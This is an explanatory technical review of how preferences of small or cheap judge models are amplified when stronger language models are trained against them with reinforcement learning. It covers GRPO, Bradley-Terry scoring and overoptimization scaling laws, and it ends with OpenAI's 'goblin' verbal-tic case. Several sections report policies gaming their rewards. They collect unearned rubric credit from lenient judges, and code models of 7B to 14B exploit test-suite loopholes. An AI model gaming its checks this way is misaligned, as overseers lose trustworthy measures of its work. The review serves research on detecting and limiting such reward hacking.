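# Which properties of a cheap judge are amplified when stronger models are trained against it

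## How a cheap judge trains a stronger model

Developers usually finish a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where the right answer is known, as in much of school mathematics, a short program can score the answers. No such program exists for an essay, a summary or a piece of medical advice, so a second language model scores those. The scoring model is called the judge, and the model being trained is called the policy. Some judges are reward models, which are trained to output a single number. Others are ordinary language models prompted to give a grade.

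The judge is often smaller than the policy, and it makes mistakes. It may give slightly higher marks to bulleted lists, confident wording or answers that agree with the user, and training rewards whatever earns higher marks. Training amplifies a property when the judge's preference for it makes it more frequent or more extreme in the policy's answers than it was before training.

A policy can pick up a judge's preference to different degrees. Suppose a judge picks the bulleted answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, and a policy uses bullets less often than that before training. If the trained policy uses bullets in about 60% of its answers, it has copied the judge's preference. If it uses them in 90%, it has amplified the preference. The policy may also learn to use more bullets only on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, in which case the preference has not generalized to other kinds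 of prompt.

### Why judges are small

The policy learns only from scored answers, so the judge must score every answer the policy samples. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each training step samples eight answers to each of 120 prompts, 960 in all, and the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria specific to its prompt. Prompts typically have seven or eight criteria, so a step needs about 7,000 verdicts, and runs of several hundred steps are common.

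OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model that follows instructions. The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion (B) parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The reward models had only 6B, partly because this "saves a lot of compute" and partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. The largest policy therefore learned from a judge about a thirtieth of its size. But that judge had learned from human rankings of answers, so it did not rely on its own understanding alone.

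In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as the judge to train a 4B policy of the same family. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion. A small linear classifier (a probe) then converts the activity in one of the judge's internal layers into a probability that the answer meets the criterion, so the judge doesn't write a verdict. They trained the probe on 3,766 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. Training against this judge raised the policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8B judge that writes out its verdicts raised the same policy's score to 0.594 and took 25 hours of judging time, compared with 2.3 hours for the probe. The probe shortened the whole run only from about eleven hours to nine, because the policy still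 has to write its answers and learn from them.

GPT-4o was also the gold judge in that experiment, the stronger judge whose scores stand in for true quality and are not used as reward. This is a weakness, because any preference the probe learned from GPT-4o's labels would count as quality in the final score. Most of the gain still appears to be real, since members of the research team preferred the trained policy to the original in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, and GPT-4o preferred it in 80 of the same 100.

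A large judge can also be cheap to run. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8B parameters but uses only 5.1B of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a run with this judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four without it. The judge was chosen with cost in mind, but it still added a third to the running time and two thirds to the GPU-hours. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, keeps its prompted judge mainly for evaluation and offers a compact text classifier for use during training. The stated reason is that calling a hosted model for every answer adds too little signal to justify the delay.

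Another way to save money is to split the work between two models. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), GPT-5 writes the criteria once for each prompt, and the much cheaper Qwen3.5-35B-A3B applies them to every answer. This judge is not smaller than the policies it trains, which have between 4B and about 30B parameters.

### From preferences to a score

A reward model starts from comparisons. People, or a stronger model, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Developers then usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer y a score r(y) such that

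P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The predicted chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(winner beats loser).

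A comparison records which answer a labeler preferred, but not why. Suppose labelers pick longer answers somewhat more often because longer answers tend to be more complete. The reward model can learn to separate length from completeness only from pairs in which the longer answer is not the more complete one. If such pairs are rare, it may learn to reward length.

A prompted judge skips this stage and works from instructions, often a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the judge takes one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and then answers true or false. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If two merits have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of −2, an answer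 with the first merit and the fault earns (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. The paper's judges (3B and 20B parameters) were larger than its main policies (1.5B and 1.7B), but the scoring rule is the same whichever is larger. A rubric leaves less room for the judge's taste than an open comparison does, but the judge still has to decide whether, for example, an answer "explains the risks clearly".

### From scores to a new policy

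The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all with the judge and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. A common method today is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers and the judge scores them. Each answer then receives an advantage:

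advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The training step makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods train an extra network to estimate the expected score on a prompt, while GRPO uses the group's mean score instead. That is why GRPO needs many answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, with a 7B policy and a 7B reward model. Many recent runs sample eight.

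If six answers in a group of eight score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The six each receive an advantage of +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. These advantages don't depend on whether 0.8 is a good score in itself. If all eight answers tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a judge's slightest preference becomes a full-strength signal when answers tie on everything of substance. Suppose seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.82 because of a bulleted list. The eighth receives +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same values they would receive if the eighth had scored 1 and the others 0.

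Most methods also limit how far the policy may drift, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare pressure between the two. Under enough pressure from either, the judge's score can keep rising while the gold judge's falls, which is called overoptimization.

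### How far a preference moves the policy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how much more frequent a property should become in an idealized training run if the judge favors it by a given amount. The paper is about models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but the algebra holds for any property of an answer.

Fix a prompt. Let π₀ be the starting policy and r the judge's score. The ideal trained policy π maximizes

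average score under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here β is the optimization strength. A large β makes distance from the starting policy cheap, so the policy chases the score harder. (DeepSeekMath and many other papers use β for the weight on the KL term, which is the inverse.) To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) under the starting policy and makes the probabilities sum to one. Some rearranging turns the objective into (log Z − KL(π, π\*)) / β. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π\* itself. Each answer keeps its original probability, times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

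Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property's frequency under π\* is the starting policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in frequency = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance over answers from the starting policy. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, which leaves

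change in frequency ≈ β × Cov₀(g, r)

Their second theorem extends this to many prompts, showing that if the covariance is positive on average, the property becomes more frequent under any sufficiently light pressure. The judge need not reward the property itself, as long as the property tends to accompany something the judge scores highly. The covariance is taken over answers the starting policy already generates, so a strange preference the judge has about answers that policy never generates has no effect.

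In the simplest case, a property adds a constant bonus b to the score, and scores otherwise follow the same distribution with and without it. The tilt then multiplies the property's odds by exp(βb). Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers have the property, which is odds of 1 to 9. At βb = 1, the odds grow 2.7 times and the frequency rises to 23%. At βb = 3, the odds grow 20 times and the frequency rises to 69%. The first-order formula gives 19% and 37%, so it is a usable approximation under light pressure but much too low under heavy pressure.

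| Frequency before training | βb = 1 | βb = 3 | βb = 5 | Best-of-16, if the judge always prefers the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.20% | 1.5% | 0.16% |

The odds of a property that starts in one answer in 10,000 grow by the same factor, but at βb = 3 it still appears in only one answer in 500. The covariance in this example is b × p(1 − p), where p is the property's frequency, so it is close to zero when the property is rare. Shapira and colleagues also prove that at every β the frequency grows at a rate equal to the covariance under the current policy. Growth therefore follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest when half the answers have the property, and slow again near the top. Reaching one half takes βb = 2.2 from a start of 10% and βb = 9.2 from a start of 0.01%. A check halfway through a run could easily miss a property that is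 still rare then but common by the end.

The same arithmetic distinguishes copying a judge's preference from amplifying it. A judge that prefers bullets in 60% of otherwise equal pairs gives them a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.41. If the policy starts with bullets in half its answers, it ends at 60% with β = 1, matching the judge's preference, and at 88% with β = 5. The judge is equally biased in both cases, so the additional increase comes entirely from the stronger training pressure.

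Under heavy training pressure, a property can become more common even if it lowers the average score. For example, if 99% of the answers with some property score 0.1 below the rest and 1% score 5 above, the property lowers an answer's score by about 0.05 points on average, and light training makes it rarer. But at β = 1, the few high-scoring answers get so much exponential weight that the odds of the property more than double. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this type, which is a reason to look at a judge's highest scores as well as its averages.

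Their third theorem gives an exact counterpart for best-of-n. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. The other n − 1 samples all score no higher than y with probability U(y)^(n − 1), and the change in a property's frequency is n times the covariance of g with that power. If the judge always scores answers with the property above those without it, the selected answer lacks the property only when all n samples lack it. For n = 16 and a starting frequency of 10%, this happens with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%, which gives the 81% in the table. Best-of-n can never multiply a property's frequency by more than n, so it is a weak way to bring out rare behavior.

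### What the formula leaves out

A real run learns only from the answers it samples, whereas the ideal policy π\* accounts for every possible answer. At 960 answers per step, a property with a frequency of 0.01% turns up about once in ten steps, and the judge's preference for it has no effect until it does. How strongly training then reinforces the property depends on the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes the case in which the judge only accepts or rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of the answers to a prompt, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). One accepted answer among eight receives 2.65, and one among 64 receives 7.9. A rare accepted answer is therefore strongly reinforced, which makes similar answers more likely to be sampled later. Chance early in a run can thus decide which of several rare properties is amplified,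 an effect that π\* does not capture.

GRPO also does not apply one fixed β. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that dividing rewards by their standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by that standard deviation, so the pressure is greatest on prompts where the scores differ least. The nominal β can also be very large. DeepSeekMath's KL weight of 0.04 corresponds to β = 25, at which a bonus of one standard deviation would multiply a property's odds by about 70 billion. The training in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used no effective KL penalty, which makes β infinite. Runs like these normally end long before they reach π\*, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves, as β does in the formula. Similarly, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affected gold quality much as stopping early would.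 The covariance is best read as a prediction of which way a property will move, and its sign did predict the direction in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a judge gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, the policy improves very slowly, however accurately the judge ranks them. The theorem concerns the plain objective, without GRPO's rescaling, but experiments with models of up to 8B parameters, including some trained with GRPO, supported it. Because the same judge may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, its bias can affect the first policy quickly and have little effect on the second.

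The formula's largest omission is generalization. It treats each prompt as a separate problem and doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some evidence on how learning spreads. An 8B model trained on chat prompts with a reward model also improved on tasks with checkable answers, about as much as models trained on such tasks directly. But the models trained with an answer checker stayed far behind on open-ended tasks. These results measure skill, and a judge's preferences may spread differently. If they spread in the same way, a preference that a policy learns from ordinary chat would carry over to other tasks more than one it learns from mathematics.

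## Larger policies trained against the same small judge

The formula from Shapira and colleagues has no term for the size of the policy, so size can matter only through the answers that the starting policy writes and the scores that the judge gives them. A more capable policy may write more answers that fool the judge, because it can produce a wider range of answers, or fewer, because it can more often earn a high score by answering well. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers keep one judge fixed and train policies of several sizes against it.

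### Two policies and a 12M judge

Gao and colleagues included such a test in their 2022 study of overoptimization. Paying people to rate the answers of every intermediate policy would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold judge. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then used 90,000 of these pairs to train the smaller judges, which were reward models with between 3 million (M) and 3B parameters.

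Most of the experiments used a 1.2B policy, and its gold score typically rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two short formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets how fast gold quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly further optimization reduces that improvement. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to optimization strength.) The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) with best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold right at the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

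Random error in the judge's scores would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high score then selects for quality and noise equally, so quality rises half as much as the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. A feature may accompany quality in all of the judge's training pairs but stop doing so once a policy takes it to an extreme. On this reading, noise lowers a, and unfamiliar extremes produce b.

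A larger judge made the gold score peak later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a was about the same for every judge, while the coefficient b shrank smoothly as the judge grew. If a/b is 3, for example, cutting b by a fifth more than doubles the distance at which the gold score peaks and raises the peak by about 70%. More training data for the judge also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not change it.

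To test the effect of policy size, the team optimized a 1.2B and a 6B policy against a 12M judge. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score, which shows how much the judge overrates the answers, was also almost the same for both. A 3B judge gave similar results. The 6B policy moved less far from its starting point than the 1.2B policy did in the same number of steps.

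This surprised the team, who thought a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. One explanation they suggest is that a larger policy starts from better probabilities, but the judge's scores change them in the same way. This fits the formula for π\* in the previous section.

The test covered only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and the gold judge was no larger than the larger policy, so it could have missed errors that a 6B model doesn't recognize. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, which theirs were not. In a footnote, they mention that other internal findings contradicted their result that larger judges did not reach the threshold of 2,000 comparisons noticeably sooner than smaller ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) mistakenly applies this footnote to the result on policy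 size.

### Rubric judges and policies of up to 32B

More recent tests use larger policies and prompted judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions, with rubric scores as the reward. The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but gave no reward. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

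OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and it may well have more than 7B parameters. The main runs therefore show the effect of training against an inaccurate judge, but not necessarily one that is less capable than the policy.

Every 25 steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and computed the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the policy's new credit was undeserved by the end of training. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

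The undeserved share can rise because a policy runs out of real improvements, even if it keeps getting undeserved credit at the same rate. But a separate benchmark suggests that quality did fall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and dropped to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, close to its best score.

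The panel can also be wrong. When medical and science experts labeled a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with them about as often as the panel's members did, while GPT-4o-mini agreed less often. Some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore be disagreement between judges that are about equally good.

Undeserved credit fell into three types. In 36% of the 53,447 cases from the four main runs, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In another 35%, the answer left the required point or its justification unstated and the judge filled it in. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, and training made them more frequent, but the proportions hardly changed with the judge, the subject or the stage of training.

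Mahmoud and colleagues then repeated the medical run with the weak judge for 14B and 32B policies. At all three sizes, the undeserved share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The policies ended with similar scores from the training judge, but the panel scored the larger policies higher, so the judge overrated them less. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy, and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32B policy, so larger policies did not consistently start to decline sooner. The team trained only once at each size, so chance could account for differences this large.

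*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical and science rubrics, with Qwen3 policies of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs twenty times as much per token. The evaluation prompts came from benchmarks outside the training set. In the table, the late score is the average over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's over those steps.

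| Policy | Medical: best gold score | Late gold score | Gap | Science: best gold score | Late gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |

The gap shrinks as the policy grows, probably because a weaker policy meets fewer criteria, which gives a lenient judge more chances to credit unmet ones by mistake. Yang and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from the size of the gap, since a judge that is always lenient by the same amount produces a gap even when the policy is not exploiting it. The drop from the best gold score to the late one is more informative, and it shows no steady trend with policy size. The 4B policy lost the most points in both subjects.

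The paper's main proposal is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. This works somewhat like training against an ensemble of judges, but without having to run several. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the 8B policy's late gold score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The gold score still declined, but by less. In science, it fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

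### When to stop, and what a better judge leaves uncorrected

In both studies, the training judge's score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so the decline was visible only to an expensive gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. For each answer, the team then computes

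log P(answer, given the prompt) − log P(answer, given the prompt and the rubric)

Dividing this by the answer's length in tokens and averaging the results gives the self-internalization gap. The gap is normally negative because these answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write if it could see the rubric.

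At all three policy sizes, the gap under the weak judge stopped closing partway through training, close to the point where the panel's score peaked. Stopping each run when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score. The gap is therefore a well-timed signal for stopping, although the possible gain by this measure was small. In the same experiment, the 7B model could already score 0.75 with the panel before training when its instructions included the medical rubric, which is more than any amount of training achieved without the rubric.

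Even with a more accurate judge, some of the gains were not real. After the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but less accurate by 0.85 and less concise by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about 1 point, compared with 2.3 points after training with the weak judge.

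The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 43% of the presence criteria, up from 28%, and 50% of the other criteria, down from 52%. This is a correlation, and the team did not test it by rebalancing the rubrics. It still suggests caution about the HealthBench result, because three quarters of that benchmark's weight also rewards presence. Training will still amplify a preference that comes from the scoring instructions if the judge is better, because a better judge will apply that preference more faithfully.

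### Where larger policies exploit more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and blood glucose control, using nine handwritten rewards that each differed from the true goal. They varied the policy's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Under five of the nine rewards, larger policies earned more reward but did worse at the true goal. In four of those cases, the true score dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain size.

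In one traffic simulation, cars join a busy highway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped the joining cars before they could merge, so the more numerous cars on the highway never slowed down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the joining cars were stuck.

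Pan and colleagues found the same kind of result when they made agents more capable in other ways. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its reward roughly constant and lowered its true score. But greater ability did not lower the true score when the reward and the goal required the same skills. In the video game, one reward was given for surviving without shooting. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true goal.

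These policies were not language models, and no learned judge was involved. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar size threshold in language models that write code. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the test software had loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete test suite served as the gold standard. After the same amount of training, a 1.5B model exploited the loopholes in 8% of its answers, a 7B model in 48% and a 14B model in 65%. Models of 7B to 8B from three families reached 45% to 50%, so the result isn't specific to one family.

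Beigi and colleagues also asked the trained models about programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They counted how often a model recognized that the program was wrong, predicted that the tests would accept it and explained why. The 1.5B model did all three in 10% of cases, the 7B model in 62% and the 14B model in 78%. Models did not always exploit the loopholes they understood. An instruction-tuned 8B Llama model explained loopholes more often than any other model in the comparison, at 82%, but exploited them in only 48% of its answers.

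Learned judges can also produce a size effect. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6B to 8B to write stories with a fixed 4B judge. That judge had learned from the labels of the gold judge, a 32B model fine-tuned on Reddit votes. They used online DPO (direct preference optimization), in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and training makes that story more probable relative to the other.

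The outcome depended on whether the 4B judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When it did, the 8B policy reached the highest gold rating of any policy size, but it peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies earned higher gold ratings. The 8B policy was still near its best at step 450, and its rating slightly exceeded that of a 4B policy trained with a 14B judge.

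Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why the 8B policy declined early under the reasoning judge. They compared policies by the number of training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them by KL divergence, so the 8B policy may have changed more in each step. The good results under the verdict-only judge are also uncertain, because the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning too and may share some of that judge's preferences. When a separate 235B model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from the policy trained against the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show a difference. The gold judge could also rate a policy highly even if its stories lack variety. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint had the same opening line.

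### Exploits that take skill

Exploiting these rewards takes different amounts of skill, so the results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o-mini gives credit to answers that cover only part of a criterion or stay on the right topic without making the required claim. Any policy writes such answers, which would explain why the undeserved share started at 39% for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies. To pass a set of tests without solving the problem, a model has to find a flaw in the testing software and write code that exploits it. A 1.5B model rarely manages this, so training has little to reinforce.

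The formula from the previous section shows how this can create a threshold. The result depends on the policy's propensity, which is how often it produces a given kind of answer before training. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.01% of a small policy's answers and 1% of a large one's, and the judge gives it the same bonus b in both. At βb = 7, the exploit reaches 10% of the small policy's answers and 92% of the large one's. At βb = 3.5, it would still be rare in the small policy but would appear in about a quarter of the large policy's answers. A gradual rise in propensity with size can therefore look like a sudden change when every policy gets the same amount of training. If that happened here, the 1.5B model might have started to exploit the tests in a longer run. The results of these experiments are consistent with this explanation, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of propensity.

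A more skilled policy also gains less from exploiting the judge. If a policy already solves a problem in most of its attempts, a false solution that passes the same tests earns no more reward than a correct one, so GRPO gives it little or no advantage. An exploit's advantage is greatest on problems the policy can't otherwise solve. The programming problems that Beigi and colleagues used were hard enough for this to matter. The 14B policy's success rate on the complete tests peaked at 49%, then fell to 12% as exploits replaced correct solutions.

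The training method can also change the result. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, on 2B and 8B models that process images and text. From 2B to 8B, the rate of exploitation dropped sharply with DAPO, but a second measure of exploitation got worse with RLOO.

There is little evidence that larger policies exploit a learned judge's common, easily triggered errors more than smaller policies do. The policies tested had at most 32B parameters, and much larger models are now in use. A learned judge may also have weaknesses that only a skilled policy can exploit, such as an inability to notice subtle mistakes, and tests with less capable policies would miss them. It is also unclear whether the judge's ability matters more than the gap between judge and policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* examines this question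 with two policy sizes, but acknowledges that two are too few to rule out a threshold.

### How much optimization a set of comparisons supports

The amount of data behind a judge also limits how far a policy can usefully go. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the outcome, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

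σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers, and p is the fraction of them that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula follows from the fact that, if quality is normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average about σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. Picking the best of N answers produces a KL divergence of about log N, so a KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly exp(K) answers and a gain of about σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect reading of the data can't find an answer better than the best of these, which is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this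 bound, with either error-free or noisy labels.

According to this formula, the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 41%. Stopping short of the useful budget gives up some of the possible gain, while exceeding it risks overoptimization.

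To test this, the team used a 70B reward model as the gold judge and trained judges of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A 4B policy generated the answers, so the judges were no larger than the policy. For each judge, the team found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. With the 0.6B judge, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results therefore rule out fast growth with more data, but they are less clear about the exact form, since plain log M explained 99.0%. With error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M for the 1.7B and 4B judges.

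The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. In the derivation, comparing two answers gives no information about the quality of any other answer. A real judge is useful because it can score new answers, and all of the answers in the test were new. The fraction p only loosely represents this ability to generalize. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies, but selected or reweighted answers from a fixed one. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so log(pM) can't be used directly as a KL budget for it.

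Policy size affects this formula only through the policy's answers, mainly through σ. If a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, it has less to gain from any judge. This may be why the 6B policy improved less than the 1.2B policy in the earlier experiment.

New comparisons can also help during a run, if developers use them to retrain the judge on the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues work out the effect from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new judge. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

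k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining the judge therefore adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the gold score. The benefit comes from the term for unfamiliar extremes, because each new judge was trained on answers like those the policy now writes. Retraining doesn't change the loss from random noise in the judge's scores, which is part of *a*.

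## Preferences for particular words and formats

A judge's preference for a particular word or format is easier to study than most of its preferences, because a short program can count the word or format in the policy's answers before and after training. Even a small policy can exploit such a preference, since it can add a bulleted list or a friendly closing line to almost any answer. The policy's ability therefore matters less than how often it already uses the word or format, and in what kind of answer.

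### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one such habit through several generations of OpenAI's models. In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

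ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" but only 2.5% of responses. Nerdy is one of several personalities users can choose, each of which adds instructions to every conversation. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

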